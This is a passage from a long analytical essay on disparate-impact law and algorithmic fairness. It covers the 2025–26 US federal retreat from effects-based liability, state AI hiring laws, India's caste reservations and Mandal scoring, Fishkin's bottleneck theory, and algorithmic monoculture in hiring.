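Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money, was the easiest target because Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination there, and agencies had added a ban on discriminatory effects by regulation. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its version on December 10, arguing that the regulation went beyond the statute and that a hospital or police force can guard against liability for unintended disparities only by taking race into account. The change took effect without the usual public comment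 period, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025).

The Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments followed between May and July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). The Department of Transportation also removed language about the effect of where agencies put their facilities, so its rule now covers only sites chosen with a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue to enforce the Title VI effects rules, so only federal agencies can enforce them.

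The next change was in lending, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had long used statistics to look for unintentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 it issued a final rule ending the practice, saying the act doesn't permit it. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), lenders will now face claims only where evidence such as emails shows intentional bias. Consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers objected that this would make bias much harder to challenge as lenders rely more on AI for credit decisions. Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, called the rule "an open invitation" to discriminate and thought the courts might reject it.

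### Disparity as evidence of intent

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself, so no agency can repeal that provision. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, offered a new interpretation in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to intent.

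The office reasons that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group. If an unequal effect alone exposes employers to lawsuits, they will make decisions by race to protect themselves, as New Haven did. The government may not discriminate by race, so, the office argues, it may not pressure employers to do so. To save the statute, the office wants courts to treat a disparity only as evidence that can "smoke out" practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act similarly.

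The office then reinterprets each of the three steps. The plaintiff must show, from the initial complaint onward, that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer needs only a rational reason for the practice, and the office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and diploma requirements are related to the job. An alternative practice must work equally well, and the plaintiff loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

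This list of presumptively valid requirements includes a high school diploma and an aptitude test, the two things Duke Power required in *Griggs*, so the company would have started with a presumption in its favor. The office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests. That is a reasonable account of Duke Power's probable motives, but the Supreme Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway.

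The office's position is harder to reconcile with the text of the statute. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is justified, and defines the word to include persuading the court. In the 1991 act, Congress also wrote that it was codifying business necessity as *Griggs* and other decisions had explained it before the 1989 ruling. The office relies on that ruling when it insists that an alternative be equally effective, although Congress told courts to define alternatives by the law as it stood the day before the ruling. The office can also cite a 1988 opinion for this requirement, but only four justices joined that part. The National Women's Law Center (2026) notes more broadly that Congress explicitly put the protection in the statute, and argues that it keeps employers to criteria that matter for the job.

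Evidence about the incentive to balance by race is mixed. Kline and colleagues found that very large American companies, which presumably worry most about such lawsuits, still favored white names on average. That would be surprising if fear of liability had made them prefer Black applicants. But the gap was much smaller than in earlier audits of other employers, so legal pressure may have had some effect. If so, it seems to have reduced discrimination more than reversed it, at least at the stage of the first phone call.

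A standard based on intent is poorly suited to software. A manager who rejects Black applicants may leave emails or a pattern of excuses as evidence of intent, but an engineer who trains a model to predict repayment may never think about race, and the model has no motives. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-care algorithm whose developer used cost as a stand-in for illness, which produced a racial gap that nobody seems to have intended.

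The office's version of the third step could still cover a case like that, if courts applied it to hospitals. Once researchers had shown that a different target found sicker patients and reduced the bias, a developer that kept the old one would have had trouble explaining why. Such alternatives are fairly easy to find with software, because a company can train hundreds of models and compare them. But this test would not help Darnell, whose low income does predict repayment. He would have to show that the lender could do equally well without considering his income, which may not be possible.

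The government does not want employers to discard their data on unequal outcomes. The agencies that repealed their Title VI rules all said that such data could still help to prove intentional discrimination, the National Law Review reports. An employer that keeps good records may therefore be creating evidence for anyone who accuses it of favoring minorities. Many employers are unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

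The US government may stop collecting some of the data anyway. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC by job category. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that they may promote racial stereotyping and encourage discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In its proposal, the commission also called the data unnecessary and said the burden on employers outweighed the benefits (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Former Democratic commissioners answered that the EEOC would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

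Losing the reports would hurt plaintiffs under either theory, because both begin with a disparity. It would also save employers little work. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, pointed out that employers would still have to keep workforce data for other purposes.

In June, the Justice Department called the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. Fifteen days later, on June 24, another part of the government renewed approval for their recordkeeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC reports that it also rescinded its 2012 guidance on criminal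 records in hiring on October 28, effective immediately.

### What the statutes and the states still require

The opinion does not bind courts. Title VII still contains the three steps, and rejected applicants can still sue under them. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. People have mostly lost the government's help, which is a large loss even where the law is unchanged, because individuals can rarely afford the experts needed to analyze a secret model.

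Age discrimination claims have stronger legal support. In 2025 a federal judge in California let a case proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 who say Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excludes age discrimination from its opinion.

Several states have gone in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or other protected traits. Connecticut changed its law in October 2026 to make clear that using an automated system is no defense to a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

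Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024, SB 24-205, and then retreated from it. The law required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact. Companies would have had to look for disparities before anyone complained, whereas the federal steps begin with a plaintiff's claim. The law also exempted systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, so its drafters had taken a position on whether past injustice should count.

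President Trump criticized the law in a December 2025 order on state AI rules, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal impacts. An accurate score can have an unequal impact, but the law covered only unlawful impacts and required only reasonable care, so a company with a well-justified score had a fair chance of complying.

The law never took effect. The legislature first postponed it to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It covers systems that use personal data to make predictions or recommendations that materially influence important decisions. According to Mills, developers must document their systems' intended uses and known limits, and companies that use them must notify the people affected. In August the attorney general's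 office published draft rules and scheduled a hearing for October 26. Mills reported the same month that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI suit, which put the January date in doubt.

### India scores its castes

India's constitution rests on the premise that some groups rank below others in society. It lets the government reserve university places and public jobs for the Scheduled Castes (once treated as untouchable), the Scheduled Tribes, and other "socially and educationally backward classes". The government can do this without anyone showing that a particular college or ministry has discriminated, but it must decide which of several thousand castes belong in the last category.

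In 1979 the government appointed a commission under the politician B. P. Mandal to work this out. The commission surveyed two villages and one urban block in almost every district, and in its 1980 report it scored each caste on eleven indicators.

| Type | Indicators | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Others consider the caste backward; it depends mainly on manual labor; far more of its members than average marry before 17; women's participation in work is at least 25 percent above the state average | 3 |
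| Educational | Children who never attended school, and children who dropped out, are each at least 25 percent above the state average; the share who finished secondary school is at least 25 percent below it | 2 |
| Economic | Family assets are at least 25 percent below the state average; families in flimsy houses are at least 25 percent above it; more than half of households are over half a kilometer from drinking water; households with loans for daily expenses are at least 25 percent above average | 1 |

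The maximum score is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 22 points. The commission classed a caste as backward if it scored at least 11 points, half the maximum.

Under these weights, a caste that met all four social indicators would score 12 and qualify, even if its members were as rich and well educated as everyone else, while a caste that met every educational and economic indicator but no social one would score 10 and fail. Poverty and bad schooling could therefore never be enough without some sign of low social standing. This is close to MacKinnon's view that material disadvantage is a result of a ranking and not the ranking itself. The first indicator was an attempt to measure the ranking directly, based on what other people think of the caste.

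Women's work counts toward backwardness because higher-ranking families often kept women at home as a mark of status. An outsider could easily have read the same statistic as a sign of women's freedom. Choosing that indicator and giving it three points required already knowing how caste works in India.

If 20 percent of a state's children had never been to school, a caste would need a rate of at least 25 percent to earn the two points. Because each caste was compared with its state's average, the same living conditions could count as backward in a rich state but not in a poor one.

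The commission listed 3,743 backward castes and communities and estimated that they made up 52 percent of the population. It had to project much of this estimate from the 1931 census, the last to publish a full count of castes. It recommended reserving only 27 percent of central government jobs for them because the Supreme Court had limited reservations to about half of all places, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes already had 22.5 percent.

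One of the commission's members, L. R. Naik, dissented, arguing that better-off farming castes would take most of the benefits from poorer artisan castes. Later evidence supports him. In 2018 another official commission examined about 130,000 central government jobs and university places reserved for these classes. It found that 97 percent had gone to about a quarter of the listed castes, while almost a thousand communities had received none.

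### Indian courts ask for numbers

The government ordered the 27 percent quota in August 1990. Students protested violently, some set themselves on fire, and the Supreme Court suspended the order that autumn. In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), the Court upheld the quota, which took effect the following year, and accepted caste as a starting point for identifying backward classes. But it excluded the "creamy layer", the most advantaged families in each caste, and confirmed that reservations should normally stay below 50 percent. So a lawyer's daughter from a backward caste may have no claim to a reserved place. Excluding these families answers part of Reed and Michaels's complaint about the United States, that closing a gap between groups mostly helps the disadvantaged group's elite.

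The Court later demanded better evidence. In *M. Nagaraj v. Union of India* (2006), it held that before reserving promotions for the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, a government must collect "quantifiable data" showing that the group is backward and inadequately represented in public jobs. In *Jarnail Singh v. Lachhmi Narain Gupta* (2018), it dropped the requirement to prove backwardness for these groups, because the constitution already presumes it. Governments still have to prove inadequate representation, and in a follow-up ruling in 2022, the Court told them to measure it separately for each grade of post.

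For other castes, a high score does not always secure a quota. A commission in the state of Maharashtra gave the Marathas, a large and politically powerful farming caste, 21.5 points out of 25 for backwardness. The Supreme Court struck down the resulting quota in 2021. It concluded that Marathas were adequately represented because the commission's own figures showed them holding roughly a third of the openly contested posts in the state government. In 2015, the court had removed the Jats, another landowning caste, from the central government's list because the evidence for including them was out of date.

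In 2021 the Court also adopted something like the American doctrine. The Indian army had required women officers in their forties and fifties to meet fitness standards that men had met when they were much younger. It also relied on old performance reports, written with little care because nobody expected women to have long careers. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India*, the Court held that this was indirect discrimination, whatever the army had intended. It discussed *Griggs* but took its test from Canada. Under that test, a court examines whether a rule affects one group disproportionately, and then whether it reinforces or worsens that group's disadvantage. The second part closely resembles Green's question of whether a decision makes social hierarchy worse.

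### Telangana's survey

The southern state of Telangana has tried to supply the kind of data the courts want. In late 2024 it sent enumerators to nearly every household to ask about caste, education, jobs, income and political office. The survey covered about 35 million people. It found that the backward classes made up 56 percent of the population, including Muslim communities that made up 10 percent. Opposition parties said the survey had undercounted the backward classes, and the state reopened it for households that had missed it.

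A group of experts led by B. Sudershan Reddy, a retired Supreme Court judge, then used the answers to build a Composite Backwardness Index, which combines dozens of measures into one score for each of about 240 castes. The group submitted its report in July 2025. Mandal's commission sorted castes into backward and advanced, whereas Telangana's index can also show which of the backward castes are worst off, which would help with the problem Naik had identified. Someone still has to decide how much weight each measure gets, because no survey can determine whether a year of schooling should count for more than a brick house.

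In March 2025 the state legislature voted, without waiting for the index, to raise the backward classes' share of university places, public jobs and local council seats to 42 percent. Together with the seats set aside for other groups, this would have brought the reserved share of council seats to 67 percent. In October the state's High Court suspended the increase for local elections. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and village elections went ahead in December under the old 50 percent limit.

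Even a good survey may not change the legal result, because the 50 percent limit doesn't depend on how many people are disadvantaged, and a group's share of the population is weak evidence of whether it lacks representation. Judges in Bihar struck down a similar increase in 2024 partly because the state relied on population shares from its own caste survey. India plans to count every caste in the national census in early 2027, and more states will probably ask for larger quotas once they have the results.

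### Who has to prove what

| Rule | What a disparity establishes | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII since 1991 | A duty to give reasons, once the plaintiff has tied it to one practice | The plaintiff proves the cause, the employer proves the need, and the plaintiff may then prove a better alternative |
| Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Possible evidence of intent | The plaintiff proves the cause and an equally good alternative, while the employer needs only a rational reason |
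| Racial remedies by American governments | Little, without identified violations | The government needs strong evidence of specific past discrimination |
| Mandal Commission | Points toward backwardness | The commission shows that a caste scores at least 11 out of 22 |
| Indian reservations under later rulings | Part of the case for a quota | The government supplies current data on representation and, for most groups, on backwardness |

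*Croson* and *Nagaraj* both require a government to produce evidence before it favors a group, but they require evidence of different things. Mandal's commission never identified anyone who had discriminated, so its report would not have met the American standard in *Croson*. Richmond could have met that standard by showing that city officials ignored qualified Black contractors, but in India that evidence would do little to establish whether those contractors' community was backward.

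The presumptions resemble the assumptions that Friedler and colleagues found in computer science. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that diplomas and test scores measure what employers need, which is close to "what you see is what you get". The four-fifths rule treats roughly equal selection rates as normal and requires an explanation when they differ, which is closer to "we're all equal". Neither presumption is a finding about any particular group. *Griggs* falls between the two, because it lets the employer prove that its measure is accurate.

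India's approach appeals to people who think hierarchy is the real problem, because it investigates hierarchy directly. It also has drawbacks that Americans might find hard to accept. Officials have to classify every family by caste, castes have a reason to compete to be called backward, and a poor family in a caste with a low score gets nothing from this part of the system. (Since 2019 India has had a separate 10 percent quota for poorer people outside the reserved groups.) The reservations also apply mainly to public jobs and colleges. A private Indian bank that scores borrowers with software faces no equivalent of the three steps in Title VII, so here American law, even after the federal retreat, still gives a rejected applicant more means to challenge the decision.

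## Judging a decision by its place in the opportunity structure

Under Title VII, a court decides whether one employer can justify one practice, but some harms appear only when many employers do the same thing. After the 2008 financial crisis, some American employers advertised jobs that were open only to people who already had one. The number of applicants per opening had risen from about 1.5 in 2007 to 6.9 in 2009, and rejecting the unemployed was an easy way to reduce the number of applications. As Fishkin explains in *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle* (2014), one employer who does this hardly changes anyone's prospects, but if many do it, people who lose their jobs may not find new ones. Each employer's reasons are the same in both cases, so one has to know what the other employers are doing to tell the cases apart.

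Critics of formal fairness look beyond the decision point to the opportunity structure, the network of decisions, qualifications and institutions through which people reach jobs, homes and other goods. One reason is that this network affects who arrives at the decision point with an advantage.

### What a local test misses

Hoffmann (2019) argues in *Where fairness fails* that researchers who study fair algorithms have picked up three habits from American antidiscrimination law. One is to look for a culprit. Courts wanted plaintiffs to identify a blameworthy person who had caused a specific harm. Researchers now look for the bad data or biased engineers behind a specific result, so they overlook unfairness that has no single source.

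Another habit is to consider one trait at a time and ask only who loses. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that some Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men on race and with white women on sex. The last habit is to focus on a few goods, mainly rights, opportunities and money. Hoffmann thinks this leaves out harms to dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls".

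Asking only who loses can hide how other people stay ahead. Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes the accounts of 10 out of 100 honest customers in each of two groups, so the false positive rates are equal. Hoffmann points out that better-off people have more time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose eight of the ten in the richer group get their accounts back within a day, but only two of the ten in the poorer group do. Two richer customers and eight poorer ones are then still without their money, even though the error rates are equal.

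An auditor could catch this by counting errors after appeals instead of before, which would mean looking beyond the decision point, as Hoffmann recommends. Hoffmann's argument is weaker where it dismisses the record of existing law. Hoffmann writes that for groups at the bottom of the hierarchy, concentrating on rights, opportunities and resources "has not worked", and cites mass incarceration and the growing racial wealth gap. Those facts show that the laws were not enough, but not how the same groups would have fared without them.

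According to Kasirzadeh, most fairness metrics are rules for distributing something, such as loans, jobs or accurate predictions, among the people whom one algorithm scores. In the story of Mandy, the single mother who received a fair loan but still faced unaffordable rents, the technology company boasts that it has "operationalized social justice" while it continues to drive up the rents that made her need a loan. Kasirzadeh warns that narrow metrics invite such "ethics washing".

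A fair loan rule might not help much when affordable apartments are scarce. If 1,200 households want the city's 1,000 affordable apartments, 200 will go without. A loan may let Mandy outbid somebody else, but the shortage will remain unless someone builds more apartments or some of the households leave.

Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of the loans is "largely beside the point" while the company remains a main source of the injustice. This seems too strong from Mandy's point of view, because she might be the one who gets the apartment. The conclusion also gives little guidance to an ordinary bank that had no part in raising rents. But the company can't cite its fair loans as evidence that it has dealt with the housing problem.

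### The warrior society

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the standard example of an unfair opportunity structure in a 1962 essay, "The Idea of Equality". In his imaginary society, warriors get the best food, housing and pay, and most of the respect. Jain and colleagues add an algorithm to the story. At sixteen, every child enters a contest of strength, endurance, bravery and strategy, and the algorithm picks the new warriors from the results.

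Suppose 1,000 children turn sixteen each year, 200 of them have warrior parents, and the army has 100 places. The algorithm scores the children only on what matters in battle. But the warriors' children have eaten better and trained at home, so they win 80 of the places. Part of their lead may not be real, since coaching can raise a child's score more than the child's fighting ability. The society could give the other children bonus points, but every place they gained that way would come from a child who scored higher and would probably object.

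So the society raises all its children in the same warrior academies from birth. Warriors' children now win about 20 of the places, in line with their share of the population. The contest satisfies Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity about as well as it can.

Each year, 900 children still miss out on the good life, and Jain and colleagues follow Fishkin in thinking that they have a complaint. Only a talent for fighting leads to a good life. A child who would have made an excellent scribe or potter had the same chance as everyone else to become a warrior, but no chance of a good life doing what she is good at. Having only one test also makes its mistakes more serious, because a child who would have fought well but fails the test has no other way to prove it.

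A need for the best possible army may justify a demanding test for warriors, but it doesn't justify the society giving warriors nearly everything worth having.

Fishkin has a harder version of the example, in which a single exam at eighteen decides which careers are open to a person. The exam is perfectly fair, and everyone who fails it does so because they chose not to study. Even then, Fishkin thinks the society should offer them another way in, such as a training program or community college. Someone who believes in desert will say that those who failed had their chance, and that a second route weakens the incentive to study. But the incentive would probably still be strong as long as passing at eighteen remained the quickest way to a good job.

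### Severity and legitimacy

Fishkin calls narrow places such as exams and credit checks bottlenecks. A fact about a person, such as race or sex, can also be a bottleneck if opportunities depend on it. In the University of Texas School of Law's *‘Bottlenecks’ Exposes Obstacles* (2014), an interview about the book that introduced the theory, Fishkin named class as the bottleneck that most deserves scrutiny.

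A bottleneck is more severe the stricter and more pervasive it is. A requirement is strict if people must meet it to proceed, and less strict if meeting it only counts in their favor. It is pervasive if it affects a large share of the paths to jobs and other valued roles. A surgeon's license is strict but not pervasive, because most jobs don't require one. A slight preference for college graduates at nearly every employer would be pervasive but not strict.

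Jain and colleagues include the number of people affected in pervasiveness, but Fishkin counts it separately in his article. If most buildings have only stairs, the few people who use wheelchairs can't enter most workplaces. Fishkin would call that severe no matter how small the group is.

Fishkin judges a bottleneck's legitimacy by what good it does. For a hiring requirement, this means roughly how well it predicts who will do the job better. This sense of legitimacy is much narrower than whether the employer's power over the applicant is justified, and closer to what Jain and colleagues call mathematical legitimacy.

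Fishkin draws the two measures as a grid, with severity on the vertical axis and legitimacy on the horizontal. The case for action is strongest where a bottleneck is both severe and arbitrary. Real requirements can be hard to place on the grid, including common ones such as credit checks and criminal-record checks.

| Requirement | Severity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking English, in the United States | High, because most jobs and much of the training for them require it | High for many jobs, low for some |
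| A clean credit report | High if most employers check | Disputed |
| No criminal record | High | Depends on the job and the age of the record |
| A minimum height, at a handful of employers | Low on its own | Low, unless the job requires it |

Opponents object to credit checks in hiring partly because the checks can keep people out of work. Someone who loses a job may fall behind on bills, fail the next employer's credit check, and so remain unable to pay. The share of people with credit scores under 600 grew from about 15 percent before the recession to about 25 percent in 2011, so the checks excluded more people when more people needed work. Opponents also think credit history is a poor predictor of job performance, which would make the checks both severe and highly arbitrary. Jain and colleagues, however, write that credit scores correlate strongly with job performance. If they are right,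 the checks are still severe but much less arbitrary.

Several states have banned most employer credit checks while allowing them where they seem most useful. Illinois, for instance, made an exception for jobs with unsupervised access to at least $2,500 in cash. These laws make the bottleneck less pervasive and the remaining checks easier to justify.

Criminal-record checks are probably more severe. A 2005 report by a project of the Justice Department and the Council of State Governments cited a survey in which 60 percent of employers said that, on first consideration, they would not hire someone released from prison. In a 2003 audit, the sociologist Devah Pager found that a criminal record cut callback rates from 34 to 17 percent for white applicants and from 14 to 5 percent for Black applicants.

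Fishkin suspects that a conviction predicts performance better than a bad credit report does. But after enough years, people with old convictions are no more likely to be arrested than anyone else, and the risk of arrest is a poor guide to how someone will behave at work. A recent theft may be a legitimate reason not to hire a cashier, while a very old one may not be.

Many cities and states have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form but often let them reject the applicant for a conviction later. This approach makes more sense as a way to loosen a bottleneck than as a way to treat something like sex discrimination, because some employers throw out applications from people they would have hired after an interview.

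But loosening one bottleneck can tighten another. If Sowell is right that employers who can't see criminal records use race to guess who has one, these laws could hurt Black applicants who have no record. Pager found that such applicants already got fewer callbacks than white applicants with a record.

The score that kept Mary Louis out of an apartment is harder to judge as a bottleneck. It was strict, because she fell short of a fixed cut-off and could not appeal. How pervasive it was depends on how many local landlords used SafeRent or something similar, and she did find one who didn't. Even with all of SafeRent's data, an auditor couldn't tell how severe the bottleneck was without knowing how other landlords screened applicants.

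### Opening more paths

There are two ways to ease a bottleneck. A society can help people through it, for instance by offering English lessons, or create ways around it, such as jobs that don't require English. Fishkin's broader ideal, opportunity pluralism, has four principles:

1. People hold many different values and goals, so they don't all compete for the same life.
2. As many valued goods as possible are less positional, and valued roles are less competitive. (A positional good, such as a degree from the most selective college, is valuable largely because other people lack it.)
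3. Many paths lead to these goods and roles, with as few bottlenecks as possible.
4. Many different authorities influence what people value and who qualifies for it.

The warrior society fails on all four counts.

Jain and colleagues apply the ideal to algorithms, defining algorithmic pluralism as a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's opportunities. Having many different algorithms isn't enough, because they might all favor the same people, and it may not be necessary either. They imagine a rich society that runs everything with one algorithm but gives good lives to the top 99 percent, and changes the algorithm every year so that a different 1 percent miss out. That society has a single decision maker and a single criterion, but people with very different talents can still live well.

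They also claim that reducing severity should take priority over improving legitimacy. They accept that an illegitimate algorithm needs fixing even if it is not severe, but they agree with Fishkin that a severe, legitimate bottleneck deserves more concern than a mild, illegitimate one. One advantage is that people can observe severity in the pattern of outcomes without first agreeing on whether the decisions are justified.

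The example of English proficiency supports their claim. Employers have good reasons to require it for many jobs, but a person who doesn't speak English is still shut out of most of the economy. It would be odd to ignore that exclusion just because each employer's reason is sound. The sensible response is to offer English lessons and drop the requirement where it isn't needed, while letting a call center keep it for staff who talk to customers. So the severity of the exclusion can show where help is most urgent without showing that employers who need the requirement should drop it.

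A firm with ten employees that refuses to hire Black people is a harder case. The firm controls a tiny share of jobs, so the bottleneck is mild. Most people would still want the law to stop it, and would not expect the government to deal with more severe bottlenecks first. Fishkin replies with the example of a few employers who set a minimum height. Each rule is a mild bottleneck, but together with other practices it forms a much larger one for women. The small firm's policy is likewise part of a severe racial bottleneck.

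That seems right, and it also explains why the law does little to stop a firm from refusing to hire left-handed people. But this explanation depends on knowing that race is a severe bottleneck and left-handedness is not. Somebody has to look at the whole society and judge which disparities between groups reflect real barriers, and Sowell and Loury would disagree about that too.

### Whether the theory avoids the dispute over injustice

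Fishkin wanted anyone who is stuck to have a way forward, whether bad luck, discrimination or their own choices put them there. This principle doesn't depend on what individuals deserve or on what society owes to groups. People with criminal convictions are the clearest test, because a court has held them responsible. A conservative who thinks they squandered their chances can still want them to find work. In 2004, President George W. Bush called America "the land of second chance" and proposed $300 million to help released prisoners with jobs and housing.

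The debates over credit checks also suggest that people can agree that a bottleneck exists without agreeing about injustice. In 2012, a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to Congress to support a national limit on the checks, and mentioned race only briefly near the end. Legislators mostly talked about the trap facing people who had lost their jobs.

*Bottlenecks and Antidiscrimination Theory*, a review of Fishkin's book, describes the older argument between supporters of anticlassification and supporters of antisubordination, who have clashed over disparate impact and affirmative action. The first group wants the law to stop people from treating individuals differently because of traits like race. The second sees the main problem as a social system that keeps particular groups at a disadvantage. Someone on either side could support a limit on credit checks without settling that argument.

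The disagreement returns when people have to decide which opportunities matter. Fishkin measures a bottleneck's pervasiveness roughly by the share of jobs it affects, but would ideally use the share of all paths to a flourishing life. He adds that some jobs are so awful that they count for little. People who disagree about what makes a life go well will therefore disagree about how severe a bottleneck is. They will also disagree about what would be lost by removing it. A follower of Nozick could accept everything Fishkin writes about credit checks and still hold that employers may hire whoever they like.

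Critics who put class first object instead that opening more paths to a good life need not let more people have one. Suppose the warrior society replaces its contest with ten, so that children can win a place by writing poetry or making pots. If it still has only 100 good lives to award each year, 900 children still go without. Fishkin's second principle helps because it calls for less competition over valued goods. But deciding how much less reopens the argument between Nozick, Rawls, and Reed and Michaels about how unequal incomes may be.

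The theory shifts much of the dispute rather than ending it. This can still be useful, because people can often agree that someone is stuck even if they will never agree on why.

### Two schools or one

Fishkin also thinks that equalizing opportunities is a confused goal, because no common scale exists for comparing them. Children's opportunities shape what they later want, so nobody can say in advance which childhood is best for a particular child. A society with one big exam makes the comparison easy, since the better childhood is whichever raises the score. The more paths a society opens, the harder the comparison becomes. (This creates a difficulty for Fishkin's own theory. If opportunities have no common scale, it is hard to say what share of them a bottleneck blocks.)

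Valvassori Bolgè (2024), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism*, interprets Fishkin as claiming that a society must choose between equal and plural opportunities, and uses an economic model to argue that it need not. The model has two occupations and a government that cares only about the worst-off person. The government pays for schooling before children know which occupation they will prefer.

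Suppose Ana could earn $20 an hour as a carpenter or $10 as a nurse, and Ben could earn $10 as a carpenter or $20 as a nurse. The government can afford enough schooling to raise wages by $10 in total. If it has only a carpentry school, it can equalize carpentry wages by spending everything on Ben, who could then earn $20 in either job. Ana could still earn only $10 as a nurse, so she would be worse off than Ben. If the government also has a nursing school, it can raise each child's higher wage by $5, so that Ana could earn $25 as a carpenter and Ben $25 as a nurse.

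| | Carpentry school only | Two schools |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as carpenter / nurse | $20 / $10 | $25 / $10 |
| Ben as carpenter / nurse | $20 / $20 | $10 / $25 |

With two schools, Ana does better and Ben's prospects mirror hers. A nursing school alone would create the same problem for Ben. Valvassori Bolgè proves that the government prefers two schools whenever some people are better at one occupation and some are better at the other, and concludes that equal opportunity requires pluralism.

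The model shows that caring about equality can be a reason to offer more than one path. It is less convincing as a reply to Fishkin, because it measures everyone's opportunities on a single scale, the expected satisfaction of their preferences, and Fishkin denies that any such scale exists. Valvassori Bolgè openly departs from Fishkin on this point. The government in the model also sorts children into schools by their early talents, which itself looks like a bottleneck. If Ana grows up wanting to be a nurse, she will earn $10 an hour and Ben will earn $25, because the government sent her to carpentry school before she knew what she wanted.

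### When employers share an algorithm

Most employers can't afford to build their own hiring software, so many buy it from the same few companies. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same screening service. Critics call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

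Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, give the main moral argument against many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They think an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person it affects. Someone rejected by one employer's software for a meaningless reason can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, that person may lose a broad range of opportunities for that reason. They call this systemic exclusion. Cathy O'Neil gives the example of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another and eventually learned that they all used the same test, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition.

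Suppose five employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, about 3 percent of applicants (0.5 to the fifth power) will be rejected by all five. If all five use the same algorithm, 50 percent will.

Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each misjudge 20 percent of people and their errors are independent, both should misjudge about 4 percent of people. If both actually misjudge 12 percent, shared failure is three times as common as expected. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used this kind of measure in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) and found that training models on the same data reliably made shared failures more common. The results were mixed when models shared a general-purpose base model but not their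 other training.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for recognizing speech, images and text. They found that some people got wrong results from every system available. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already served correctly.

These studies show that different systems often fail the same people, but neither followed applicants through a real job market. That matters because employers have a limited number of jobs, so hiring one applicant leaves fewer for the rest, whereas every speech recognition system could understand every speaker.

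### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use this fact against the charge of systemic exclusion. In the example of five employers, about 97 percent of applicants get at least one offer if the employers use separate algorithms, compared with 50 percent if they share one. They point out that such comparisons assume more jobs when the algorithms are separate. If employers have a fixed number of positions to fill, the same number of people will be left without work under either system.

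Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and C comes last in two of them. So if every ranking is equally likely, C goes jobless a third of the time.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Firm 1 puts A first in 12 of the pairs, and in half of those Firm 2 prefers B to C. Firm 1 puts B first in another 12, and in half of those Firm 2 prefers A to C. C therefore goes jobless in 6 + 6 = 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again a third.

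With separate algorithms, C can miss out even after coming second at both firms, if one hires A and the other hires B. Whoever ends up jobless has been passed over by every firm, whether or not the firms share software.

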